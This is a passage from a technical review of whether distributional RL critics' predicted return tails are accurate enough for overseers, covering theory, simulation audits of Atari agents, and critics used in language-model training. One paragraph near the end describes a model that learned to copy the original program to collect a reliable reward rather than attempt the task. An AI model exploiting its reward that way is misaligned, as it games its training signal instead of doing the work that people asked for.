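up to logarithmic factors. Going from 50 quantiles to 200 therefore doubles the bound unless the agent also collects four times as much data.

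A rough calculation shows where the $m$ comes from. The lowest quantile is at level $\tau = 1/(2m)$. With $n$ samples, the error in the share of returns below a point near that quantile is about $\sqrt{\tau/n}$. Dividing this by the density of returns at that point gives the error in the return. The density is low where outcomes are rare, and if it falls in proportion to $\tau$, the error in the return is proportional to $\sqrt{\tau/n}/\tau = \sqrt{2m/n}$. With 1,000 direct samples of the return and 200 quantiles, the estimate of the lowest quantile depends on the two or three samples expected to fall below it.

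The same paper shows that, with smooth rewards, even the largest gap between the fixed point and the true distribution vanishes as $m$ grows. The smoothness assumption excludes all the earlier examples, because rewards of exactly 2 or −1 have no density, and neither does a fixed accident penalty of 100. The assumption also requires every state to sometimes produce rewards close to the worst possible one, so that evidence about bad rewards is available everywhere. Real hazards often occur in only a few states and cause a loss of fixed size.

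Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the dependence on $m$ is real or comes from the method of proof, and found that the answer depends on the rewards and the measure of error. If the density of rewards stays above some positive level right up to the worst reward, even the largest quantile error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the number of quantiles. If the density fades to zero at the extremes, the order-1 and order-2 errors still don't depend on $m$, because each quantile counts for only $1/m$ of the average, which offsets the noise in the outermost ones. In this case, though, a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$ can be unavoidable for the largest error.

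They proved that last point with a two-state problem in which the lowest quantile falls where rewards are extremely rare. In the limit of large samples, no method can avoid the growth. The construction works only for certain numbers of quantiles, which soon exceed 10^20, so although it settles the question in principle, it doesn't show that a critic with 200 quantiles will have this problem.

For an overseer, the result favours CVaR over the lowest quantile. The 5% CVaR from 200 quantiles averages ten estimates, and its error is at most 20 times the order-1 error, so its guarantee also doesn't get worse as $m$ grows. The lowest quantile has no such guarantee when bad rewards are rare. That makes the worst predicted return the least reliable number on the screen and weakens the earlier case for printing it beside the CVaR for actions with very large possible losses, though it can still be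 worth showing.

Cheng and Zhang also give a bound on the largest error, and this bound doesn't grow with $m$ when the density fades to zero. It depends on the probability of the rarest transition between states. With ten states and 95% confidence, the bound is uninformative below about 6,800 samples per state and action if that probability is 50%, and below about 1.7 billion if it is 0.1%. An actual learner would surely do better than these worst-case figures. But the bound requires 100 times as much data when the rarest transition is ten times rarer, and dangerous transitions tend to be the rare ones.

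### How long the updates take

The model-based method computes its fixed point directly, whereas most agents move towards theirs in small steps. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* how fast the standard quantile update converges if every state receives a fresh sample at each of $T$ steps. With a constant learning rate, the influence of the starting values gradually fades, and the estimates then fluctuate around the fixed point. The fluctuations scale with the square root of the learning rate, so more training at the same rate doesn't remove them. If the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, with suitable constants, the largest quantile error falls as $\sqrt{m/T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the first bound for the model-based method.

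These rates apply only after a burn-in period, which the agent needs in order to get close to the fixed point. In simulations with a single state, seven quantiles and 100,000 steps, Cheng and colleagues found that the error leveled off with a constant learning rate but kept falling with decreasing learning rates.

Estimates of extreme quantiles move slowly. Their updates are less noisy than those in the middle of the distribution, which allows the good final rate, but the average update towards the right value is also smaller. It is smallest where the distribution has a gap. For example, a critic with 200 quantiles and a learning rate of 0.05 might be learning the version of action B that has a 0.5% chance of losing 88, with its lowest estimate starting at 12. An ordinary outcome raises that estimate by 0.05 × 0.0025, and a loss lowers it by 0.05 × 0.9975. On average it falls by 0.000125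 per update, so it takes about 800,000 updates to get from 12 to −88.

By then the agent has seen the loss about 4,000 times. Halfway to that point, after about 2,000 losses, the lowest estimate is −38 and the estimated 5% CVaR is 7, although its true value is 2. So the predicted tail can be better than the true one even when the data contain many bad outcomes. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the estimates fluctuate more afterwards.

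### Deep networks and changing policies

None of these theorems covers the agents people train on images or other complex inputs. The proofs for quantile critics rely on separate estimates for each state, so an update for one state doesn't change the stored estimates for another. A deep network uses the same parameters for all states, so it can make predictions for states it has never visited. But an update for a common, safe state can also change its prediction for a rare, dangerous one. Cheng and Zhang cite some finite-sample theory for grid-based critics with linear models, but these models are much simpler than deep networks. Rowland and colleagues list function approximation and changing policies as open problems for their analysis of the quantile update.

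A changing policy is a problem even without a network. The convergence proof by Bellemare and colleagues holds only for a fixed policy. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* adds that, while the agent is improving its policy, the update may have no fixed point, in which case the error bounds have nothing to refer to.

One can partly get around this by first learning a good policy, then holding it fixed and estimating its return distribution as a separate task, as Zhang and colleagues point out. For an overseer, this would mean freezing the agent before deployment and training the critic on fresh data from the frozen policy. The policy would then meet the theorems' assumption, but the critic network still wouldn't, so the only way to check its predicted tail is to compare it with the returns the agent gets when it runs.

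## Experiments: learned distributions checked against simulated futures

In a simulator, a tester can compare a critic's predictions with actual returns. The tester saves the game in some state, restarts it from there a few thousand times and records the return of each rollout. With enough rollouts, the recorded returns approximate the true return distribution for the agent's policy, and the tester can measure how far the learned distribution is from it. Papers on distributional methods often omit this check, because an agent can score well with wrong distributions as long as their means rank the actions correctly.

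### Early comparisons

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021) built a 7-by-7 grid in which an agent has to reach a target and avoid a trap, with chance affecting both its moves and its rewards. The best policy is easy to work out by hand, so they could simulate the true return distributions and plot them over the learned ones for one state. C51's curve was satisfactory, but QR-DQN, IQN and a related quantile method misrepresented the distribution's shape, although all of them had learned an optimal policy.

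They blamed a step that averages quantiles over the possible next states. Suppose an action has a 98% chance of leading to a state worth exactly 12 and a 2% chance of leading to one worth exactly −88. Averaging the two states' quantiles, weighted by probability, gives 0.98 × 12 + 0.02 × (−88) = 10 at every level, so the mean is right but the possible return of −88 has disappeared. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge this fault in their own critic when it learns from one observed next state at a time. But this averaging doesn't explain the errors of QR-DQN and IQN very well, because the exact quantile rule compares each estimate with individual targets, not averaged ones.

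The smoothed loss that many quantile agents use is a more likely cause. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Dual Expectile-Quantile Regression*, Jullien, Deffayet and colleagues (2023) trained IQN with and without smoothing on five Atari games, and measured the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles relative to the scale of the predicted returns. The distance was 1.25 without smoothing and 0.144 with it. They didn't compare either figure with simulated returns, so the wider distribution may also have been wrong. Even so, the choice of loss alone can remove most of the spread that an overseer would see.

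Checking only the mean does not reveal that a learned return distribution has collapsed. In a chain task that Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) used in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, one training objective could shrink the distribution's spread to almost nothing while its predicted mean stayed about as good as that of objectives that fitted the distribution well.

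Théate and Ernst (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a cautious agent on three 3-by-3 grids and judged its learned distributions accurate "qualitatively from a human perspective", but did not report how far they were from the true ones. In one grid, the risky goal gives a reward of about 1 with probability 75% and about −1 with probability 25%. Both peaks are easy to see on a plot, but a loss with 2% probability would be a small bump, and a reader could fail to notice whether the critic had learned it.

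### How the audit works

Prasad replaced visual judgement with statistical tests. The audit covers 33 agents trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents learned each game. Chance enters because new objects appear at random and because the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen. The procedure for each agent is as follows:

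1. The agent plays until it has visited 2,000 different states.
2. In each state, the program takes the two actions with the highest predicted means and calculates how strongly their predicted distributions disagree about risk.
3. It ranks the states by this figure and selects 49 of them, seven from each of seven bands that run from the top 0.5% to the bottom half.
4. For each selected state and each of the two actions, it restarts the game 2,000 times, forces the action once and then lets the agent play on, for at most 1,000 steps.

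The figure in the second step is the excess Wasserstein gap:

$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1, Z_2) - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two return distributions, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their means, and $W_1$ is the order-1 Wasserstein distance, which averages the gaps between the distributions' quantiles. The excess is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. If the excess is positive, each action is better at some quantiles, so a cautious person and one who looks only at averages might choose differently.

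Of the two earlier actions, A always returns 10, and B returns 12 except for a 2% chance of −88. Their quantiles differ by 98 over the lowest 2% of outcomes and by 2 over the rest, so $W_1$ is 0.02 × 98 + 0.98 × 2 = 3.92. The means are equal, so the excess is also 3.92. If B's usual return rises to 13, $W_1$ becomes 4.90 and the gap between the means becomes 0.98, so the excess is still 3.92.

Two tests compare a predicted trade-off with the simulations. For the first, the program randomly splits the 2,000 rollouts of a single action into halves and calculates the excess between them. Both halves come from the same distribution, so this excess is noise. The trade-off counts as confirmed if the simulated excess between the two actions is larger than noise would produce. For the second test, the program resamples the rollouts many times to get a range of plausible values for the true excess.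 The trade-off counts as refuted if the critic's figure is above 97.5% of these values. Many trade-offs are neither confirmed nor refuted. A correction for multiple testing keeps the expected share of false findings at 10%.

The project took 9.6 million rollouts and cost less than $9 in computing time, so anyone with a fast simulator can afford this kind of check.

### Two earlier audits that went wrong

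Prasad had already run two audits, and both gave convincing but false results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and the supposedly true distribution was a single spike. Compared with that spike, all the predicted risk appeared to be false. Prasad noticed the error only because the game had random arrivals, yet the restarts showed no randomness.

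The second audit erred in the other direction, mistaking noise for confirmation of two-thirds of the trade-offs. Prasad had counted any excess above a small fixed threshold as real, but two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the excess between them is above zero even when there is no trade-off. In one Breakout state with widely varying returns, 200 rollouts per sample gave an average excess of about 0.07 from noise alone, and 5% of comparisons gave more than about 0.22. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts. With 2,000 rollouts, the tests can detect a true excess of about 0.07 in a typical state.

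Checking a CVaR by simulation can be unreliable because few rollouts fall in the tail and those few may be duplicates. A 5% CVaR from 200 rollouts depends on only the worst ten, and if the simulation reuses a random seed, all ten may be copies of the same rollout.

### Predicted trade-offs that did not exist

Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted excess, the simulations refuted most of the trade-offs in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and game.

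| Share refuted in the top 2% | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

In the other 98% of the ranking, the refuted share was between 5% and 20%. Part of this drop comes from the test itself, since a small predicted excess can hardly lie above the simulated range. After the correction, Prasad could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states.

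The clearest errors are in Breakout, in states where the agent has already missed the ball and can't recover. All 2,000 simulated futures give the same return, but the critics predicted wide distributions that crossed each other, with an excess of up to 0.44. Such states made up 14 of the 70 top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN. An overseer would have been told that the risk was uncertain when the outcome was already fixed.

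A critic can reasonably predict spread in a state with a settled outcome if two different situations look identical to the agent. Prasad measured how much this could matter, and in states where it mattered little, the refuted share for QR-DQN was still 80% in Breakout and 91% in Asterix.

Better play didn't lower the refuted share either. Across the 33 agents, the share had almost no correlation with the final score. In three Breakout runs that Prasad audited during training, the share was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The errors also differed between agents. When Prasad gave the same states to the four other QR-DQN agents trained on the same game, they typically reproduced only 3.8% of the size of a top-ranked trade-off.

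This pattern suggests that the errors come from the training process. All three algorithms learn from their own predictions while the policy keeps changing, and the resulting curves contain random errors that differ from run to run. Ranking thousands of states by predicted excess then puts the largest errors at the top. An overseer who asks for the states with the most striking risk differences selects for these errors in the same way.

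Prasad also audited two ready-made QR-DQN agents for the full Atari games. In Breakout, the simulations refuted all 14 top-ranked trade-offs. In Seaquest, they refuted only 2 of 14, but the predicted trade-offs were too small for the tests to refute more. The audit included repeated actions, which were absent from both agents' training, so it tests where false spread appears but is not a fair repeat of the main experiment.

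### A corridor with known gambles

An audit might confirm nothing because it is unable to confirm anything, so Prasad built a game with known answers. The game is a corridor of ten steps. At each step, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or flip a fair coin for 0.5 plus or minus a stake. The stakes range from 0 to 2, and the agent can see all of them from the start. Both choices have the same mean, so when the stake is above zero, they differ only in risk.

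Three QR-DQN agents learned this game, and the same tests confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, or 97%. The four exceptions were steps with a stake of zero, where there was no real trade-off. The correlation between predicted and simulated excess was 0.92. When the two actions had clearly different CVaRs, the critic identified the safer one 99–100% of the time. In a version with smaller stakes, between 0.05 and 0.4, the tests confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every stake, and the correlation was 0.89.

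The 97% confirmation rate shows that the tests can detect a real trade-off, because a confirmation depends on the simulations. It does not measure the agents' accuracy. The evidence that the agents had learned the risks comes from the correlation and the correct choices. Even here, the critics ranked the gambles well but understated their size. That would be good enough for choosing between actions, but an alarm with a fixed threshold could still fail to go off.

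Risk is also unusually easy to learn in the corridor. The agent sees the size of each gamble, the coin flip settles it at once, and the bad outcome happens half the time, so every visit to a step gives clear evidence. Overseers of real systems are more likely to worry about losses that are rare, arrive many steps later and depend on something the agent can't see. The experiment shows that QR-DQN can learn risk when none of these difficulties is present, but it doesn't show which of them causes the failures.

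### Games with little risk to find

In MinAtar, the correlation between predicted and simulated excess was close to zero in all three games. Prasad also shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predicted excesses among its audited states and repeated the tests. The simulations refuted 81% of the top-ranked trade-offs after shuffling, compared with 79% before. Prasad concludes that the critics do no better than chance at assigning their strongest predictions to the right states.

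The inference is weaker than it looks because the games contain so few trade-offs. If the true excess is close to zero in every state, shuffling the predictions among states barely changes the refuted share. The correlation will also be near zero, since the true figures vary only through noise. A critic that could locate real trade-offs perfectly but added false ones elsewhere would get the same results in these games.

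The audit found a high rate of false alarms. Critics predicted trade-offs that weren't there, most strongly in the states an overseer would look at first. The audit gives almost no evidence about missed dangers, because there were no real trade-offs for the critics to miss. The missing experiment would test critics in a game as complex as Seaquest with real, known gambles built into it. Prasad acknowledges having no ground truth for faint risks that are tied to how a game unfolds.

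Trade-offs are also scarce in settings other than MinAtar. The audit forces an action for one step and then returns control to the same policy, and one step seldom changes the long-run risk much. The same is true of an agent that steers a car many times a second. Comparing two nearly identical steering angles tells an overseer little about whether the car should continue at all.

### Did the CVaR advice pick the safer action?

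A critic with a poor curve might still be good at picking the safer action. Prasad tested this in the top-ranked states where the simulations showed a clear difference between the CVaRs of the two actions. The table shows how often the safer action was the one with the better predicted 10% CVaR, and how often it was the one with the higher predicted mean. Regret is the average CVaR lost by not always picking the safer action.

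| Agent and game | States | Safer pick, by CVaR | Safer pick, by mean | Regret, by CVaR | Regret, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

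IQN's advice was good in Breakout (79% against 42% for the mean), no better than chance in Seaquest, and poor in Asterix (47% against 73%). Prasad found no rule for predicting which kind of advice a user would get.

These samples are small, and states from the same agent probably share errors. QR-DQN's 34% correct in Seaquest has about a 4.5% chance of arising from coin flips, which is weak evidence given the comparisons across three games, three algorithms and two CVaR levels. Its 24% correct at the 25% level is stronger evidence, with a 0.08% chance of arising the same way. These results suggest that the advice was unreliable, and likely worse than guessing in Seaquest.

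In games without trade-offs, accurate means would pick the safer action every time, because an action that is at least as good at every quantile has both the better mean and the better CVaR. The column for the mean shows that QR-DQN's means did so in only 44% of states in Breakout. Undetected trade-offs can't explain this. If the action with the truly higher mean had a 10% CVaR that was worse by 1.36, the excess would be at least 2 × 0.1 × 1.36 = 0.27, about four times what the tests can usually detect. The likelier explanation is that the predicted means were often in the wrong order. QR-DQN's success in Breakout is therefore partly due to a weak baseline, and the test as a whole measures errors in the distributions' locations as much as errors in their tails.

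### Three repairs

Prasad tried three remedies, with three runs per game. The first was to train QR-DQN to maximise its own 25% CVaR instead of the mean. The agents still played well, but the simulations refuted 88–98% of their top-ranked trade-offs and confirmed none. Evidently, training an agent to act on its predicted tail doesn't by itself make that prediction more accurate.

The second remedy averaged the quantiles of five networks that learned from the same stored experience. Compared with a single network, this lowered the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The simulations also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, so the game contains some real trade-offs, at least for that agent's policy and choice of actions.

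Five networks with shared data may make similar mistakes. A simpler filter would be to ignore any predicted trade-off that other, separately trained agents don't also predict. Such agents reproduced only 3.8% of one another's top-ranked trade-offs, so this filter would probably have removed most of the false alarms in MinAtar. These games can't show whether it would also have removed real warnings, and agents with different policies may correctly predict different trade-offs.

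For the third remedy, Prasad fitted a curve that converts predicted excess into simulated excess on some of the states, then applied it to the others. In the corridor, this corrected the understated sizes and kept 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, it reduced the largest predictions to 12–22% of their size and kept none of the real trade-offs. Prasad takes this as evidence that the critics had no usable information about the true risk. But these games have almost no trade-offs, so reporting none is nearly correct, and the result is open to the same objection as the shuffling test.

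In a further experiment, Prasad narrowed down the cause by training the same kind of network directly on the simulated distributions, which it could fit. Groom and colleagues had similar success with IQN and C51 on small problems whose returns had two, three or four separate peaks. Their networks learned from freshly drawn returns instead of their own predictions, and came much closer to the true distributions than the newer critics in the comparison. The networks can therefore represent the right curve. This adds to the case for training a separate critic on the finished agent using completed rollouts, but neither experiment shows how well such a critic would do in states far from its training data.

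### The level of one action's tail

The excess compares two actions, but an overseer deciding whether to halt an agent needs to know the absolute level of the tail for the agent's next action. Suppose action D returns 10 with probability 98% and −88 with probability 2%. Its excess compared with A is zero, because A is at least as good at every quantile. The audit would therefore rank this state at the bottom, even though D has a serious tail risk. It would also fail to detect a critic that predicts returns 30 points too high for both actions, because the two errors cancel out.

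A refuted trade-off implies some error in the level. In the Breakout states where the outcome is certain, an excess of 0.44 means at least one of the two predicted distributions is wrong by 0.22 or more on average over its quantiles. An average error of 0.22 would put the 5% CVaR off by 4.4 points if it all fell in the worst 5% of outcomes, but would not affect the CVaR if it all fell in the upper half. Prasad has released the raw returns, so other researchers could calculate the CVaR errors directly.

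Two other groups compared whole distributions with simulated returns. Groom and colleagues froze a trained policy for a simulated robot arm before training several critics to predict its returns, so a changing policy could not have caused the errors. They checked 1,578 pairs of states and actions. The typical order-2 Wasserstein distance from the simulated returns was 12.2 for C51, 16.7 for IQN, 18.6 for their own critic and 54.2 for Value Flows, an earlier critic of the same type as theirs. C51 was the most accurate here and looked best in the 2021 grid world, but it did worse than the mean in every game in Prasad's decision test, so a good overall fit apparently doesn't guarantee that a distribution will help identify the safer action.

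Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison for four simulated walking and running robots, but their critics learned while the policy was still changing. They froze each policy afterwards to simulate its returns. They removed any error in the mean, then divided the remaining distance between the predicted and simulated distributions by the standard deviation of the simulated returns. On this scale, a critic that predicted no spread would score 1.

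| Robot | IQN | Their own critic |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 3.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 10.36 | 2.25 |

IQN's predicted shape was therefore less accurate than predicting no spread for two of the robots, and about equally accurate for a third. The simulated physics is deterministic, so the true spread may be small, which would inflate the ratios. Still, an overseer who read the width of IQN's curve for Hopper as risk would have been badly misled, even with the mean corrected, a correction an overseer couldn't make.

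All of these distances cover the whole distribution. For rare losses, the most direct evidence comes from a small task built by Haußmann and Kandemir, in which a risky action leads to a catastrophe with a known probability. They tested critics that represent the return distribution with 128 equally weighted returns, much as QR-DQN does, although with different training rules. When the catastrophe had a probability of 0.5% and came two steps after the action, one of the 128 returns should have represented it, since 0.5% is closer to 1/128 than to zero. But all six critics of this type underestimated the probability by a factor of more than 100. The new critic, which learns a smooth density instead, was off by a factor of about 1.2.

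More returns improved the estimates. With 2,048, one of the older critics came within a factor of 1.3 of the true probability, and it estimated the average return in the worst 0.1% of cases far better than the new critic did. Haußmann and Kandemir found that such critics need about $10/p$ returns to locate a catastrophe of probability $p$, or 2,000 for a probability of 0.5% and 10,000 for 0.1%. The QR-DQN agents in Prasad's main audit had 51 returns.

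## Experiments: agents trained to avoid the tail

Researchers more often train an agent to act on its predicted tail than check that tail against simulations, and they report that the agent behaves more safely than one that maximises the mean. This is some evidence that the predictions are accurate, because a critic whose predictions were pure noise wouldn't help an agent avoid losses. But an agent needs much less knowledge to pick the safer of two actions than to forecast how badly either could go, and nearly all of these studies measured only the returns of the trained agents.

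### A spacecraft that skips risky targets

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that has 25 days to inspect up to four objects in low Earth orbit. An ordinary inspection always earns the object's value, between 1 and 4. A high-risk inspection, such as one of a tumbling object, earns the value plus 2.5 with probability 85% and loses 8 with probability 15%. High-risk inspections earn more on average, so an agent that maximises the mean favours them.

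The agents used QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. They scored each action as its predicted mean minus a weight times its predicted variance, then chose the action with the highest score. Abdin trained three agents at each weight and ran all of them on the same 4,000 test missions.

| Weight on variance | Mean return | Variance | 10% quantile | Missions with a return below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
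| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |

At the highest weight, the worst return in 12,000 missions also rose from −22.6 to −14.8, while the mean return fell by about a quarter. The drop in lost missions is far too large to be sampling error. The worst returns are weaker evidence because each comes from a single mission: −22.6 is consistent with three failed inspections, and −14.8 with two.

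The scenario is small enough for Abdin to calculate the highest possible mean at each level of variance. The policies with the highest mean at about the same variances as the two cautious agents lost 14.2% and 11.6% of missions, while the agents lost 10.0% and 7.5%. Variance across all missions includes harmless differences between rich and poor sets of targets. The agents' score penalises only the variance still to come in the current mission, most of which comes from failed inspections.

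These figures describe what the finished agents did. Abdin did not compare the predicted quantiles with the actual returns, although the test missions would allow a simple check. If the critic's predictions are accurate, the share of its quantiles below zero at the start of a mission, averaged over all 4,000 missions, should be close to the share of missions the agent loses. A large gap would show that the critic is wrong, though a critic could match the overall loss rate and still fail to tell dangerous missions from safe ones.

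### How a wrong forecast can lead to a safe choice

Suppose the spacecraft has time for one more inspection and can choose between an ordinary target and a high-risk one, each with a value of 2.5. The ordinary target returns 2.5. The high-risk target returns 5 if the inspection succeeds and −8 if it fails. If the critic puts the probability of failure at $p$, an agent with a weight of 0.1 gives the high-risk target a score of

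$$5 - 13p - 0.1 \times 169\,p(1-p)$$

At the true probability of 15%, the score is about 0.9, so the agent picks the ordinary target. It makes the same choice for every $p$ above about 9%. Two critics that estimated the probability of failure at 10% and 100% would therefore lead to the same behaviour here, but they would give an overseer very different forecasts.

Overestimating the danger never makes this agent take the risk, so any source of pessimism can make an agent safer, even one unrelated to the true odds. Designers often add pessimism on purpose, for example by training two critics and using the lower prediction.

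Pessimistic errors also tend to last, because an agent that avoids an exaggerated danger collects no data that could correct the critic's forecast. An overseer who compares the agent's choice with the alternatives it rejected may then see dangers that don't exist. Errors that understate a danger are easier to correct, since the agent takes the risk and sooner or later sees the loss.

Abdin's agents also had unusually good information, because their input included the current failure probability of every target. A rule that avoids any target with a failure probability above zero would reduce losses without a return distribution. When the input doesn't label the danger, CVaR advice can fail even for a choice between two actions. Prasad found that in some games it did no better than guessing.

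### Learning caution from recorded data

An agent that learns by acting will suffer some of the losses it should avoid. Offline reinforcement learning prevents this by training on a fixed set of recorded experience, but the agent then can't test its predictions. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) trains an agent in this setting to imitate the recorded actions while maximising the 10% CVaR that an IQN critic predicts. The agent was tested on simulated walking and running robots, with rare, large penalties for running too fast or leaning too far.

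In the main comparison, the new agent had the best CVaR and the best mean on all six tasks. These figures came from actual returns over 50 rollouts per task, so each CVaR is the average of only the five worst returns. A second comparison used longer runs and tested the agents at a fixed point in training, which removes the effect of choosing which saved version to test. There, the new agent had the best CVaR on only two tasks. On each of the other four, at least one method that ignores risk did better, though the margins of error were wide.

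Fukazawa and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two goals. The table gives these agents' CVaR on two tasks and the share of their actions that were far from anything in the recorded data.

| Training goal | CVaR, HalfCheetah | CVaR, Walker2d | Unfamiliar actions, HalfCheetah | Unfamiliar actions, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and predicted CVaR | 341.0 | 128.3 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
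| Imitation only | 269.5 | −95.6 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Predicted CVaR only | −28.3 | −53.0 | 13.0% | 62.9% |

Adding the predicted CVaR to imitation raised the actual CVaR on both tasks, so the critic's predictions were probably somewhat useful for actions close to the data. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from predicting the tail, because no version combined imitation with the predicted mean. Without imitation, the agents drifted towards unfamiliar actions and earned almost nothing, most likely because the critic predicted good tails for actions it had no data on. If so, an overseer would have seen reassuring forecasts for an agent that was failing.

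Some of the training choices also bias the predictions. The method builds its training targets from the lower of two critics' predictions. In some settings it also clips those targets to between −300 and 300, or −150 and 150, to dampen rare outliers, which are what an overseer wants to know about.

Fukazawa and colleagues estimated CVaR 100 times in each of 2,000 states. This showed how much the estimates varied, but a critic's estimates can be consistent and still wrong. The researchers suggest that a different kind of critic might improve tail calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual tails.

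CODAC, an offline method from 2021, deliberately trains its critic to be pessimistic. When Fukazawa and colleagues ran it on their tasks, its agents committed few safety violations, but their mean returns in the main comparison were between −48 and 34, while the new method's were between 386 and 1,709. CODAC's agents may have committed few violations because they barely moved, and so seldom ran too fast.

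### Caution without a forecast

Luo and Delage tested their CVaR method, which adds learned quantiles to the training objective, on three tasks where the cautious choice is easy to recognise. In a maze, the short route crosses a square whose reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30, and a longer route avoids it. A lunar lander gets a random bonus or penalty if it lands on the right-hand half of the ground. An agent balancing a pole on a cart gets noisy rewards if the cart moves right.

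Over ten training runs per task, agents trained with the method settled on the long route in the maze and nearly always landed on the left in the lander task, where they also had the highest CVaR. Luo and Delage measured returns and how often the agents made the cautious choice, but did not check whether the learned quantiles were accurate.

The basic comparison method, which learns only from the worst complete runs, has no critic. It never learned the maze. In the pole task it learned slowly, but it mostly kept the cart out of the noisy region. An agent can therefore learn to be careful without producing any forecast that an overseer could read.

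None of these tasks involves a rare loss. In the maze, about half of all visits to the noisy square bring a below-average reward, so a few visits are enough to reveal the risk.

*Beyond Expected Value* (2026) reports gains unrelated to the tail in conservation planning, where an agent chooses which areas to protect. Replacing the ordinary critic with IQN improved conservation outcomes and training efficiency without a risk-sensitive objective. Adding a CVaR objective did not help further, which the paper attributes to the small variation in outcomes.

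### Distributional critics for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes when the answer is complete. Its source is either a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or an automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong. In PPO, a widely used training algorithm, the critic predicts the average return. Several recent methods replace this critic with a distributional critic.

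*Start Classifying* (2026) notes that if a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting, the probability of success determines the whole return distribution. That probability is also the mean return, so the CVaR adds no information beyond the mean. The 5% CVaR is zero whenever the probability of success is 95% or less, as it is for hard problems. At 97% it is 0.4, because failures make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of returns.

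*Start Classifying* is unusual in comparing a critic's forecasts with simulated futures. It estimated the true chance of success for 7,680 partial solutions to competition maths problems by having the language model finish each one 256 times. Where that chance was above zero but below 50%, the ordinary critic was overconfident. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.296, while a critic that always predicted 50% would have scored no worse than 0.25.

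A critic trained with HL-Gauss, the classification method described earlier, scored 0.121. The average accuracy of the language model trained with this critic also rose, from 15.9% to 18.7%. Forecasts and performance both improved here, but the forecasts were of the mean.

In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that predicts 200 quantiles at every token. The noisy rewards came from a reward model for dialogue and, for maths and science, from labels chosen by majority vote among five of the model's own answers. To limit the damage from wrongly low rewards, Zhu and colleagues shrank the lower tail and widened the upper one. One part of the training loss penalises the critic only when its lower tail is more spread out than the target's.

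After training on maths, the model averaged 39.70% accuracy on seven maths and science tests, compared with 34.72% for PPO. An overseer should expect this critic to understate the downside, because its designers built it to. Pessimism could make agents safer in the earlier experiments, but here an optimistic bias went with higher scores.

In *Beyond Scalar Critics*, Liu, Chen and colleagues use a critic that learns both a grid of probabilities and a set of quantiles, and they amplify some of the predicted tails when they update the language model. They report a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO on maths benchmarks. *DisPPO* applies a similar idea to maths, database queries and tool use, and *DFPO* (2026) also carries quantiles through the calculation that determines the model's updates.

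*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) works without a critic and focuses on the upper tail, where the rare, very good answers are. The model writes a group of answers, and the method gives extra weight to rewards that few of them reach. If four answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the best gets three times the weight of the second best, compared with twice the weight if only reward counted.

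In one test, training on the tail made a language model less cautious. The model rewrote slow programs to make them faster. Its reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speed-up for a correct one. With two standard methods, the model learned to copy the original program, which was correct more than 98% of the time and gave a reward of about 1. With the tail method, it kept trying risky rewrites. Fewer of its programs were correct, but its mean reward during training reached 2.92. On new problems, the best of its 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

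None of these rewards measures harm. In the programming test, a wrong program receives a reward of 0 whether it prints one wrong digit or deletes the user's files. With majority-vote labels, a right answer can receive 0 if most of the model's earlier answers were wrong in the same way.

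## Methods that attach a margin of error to the tail

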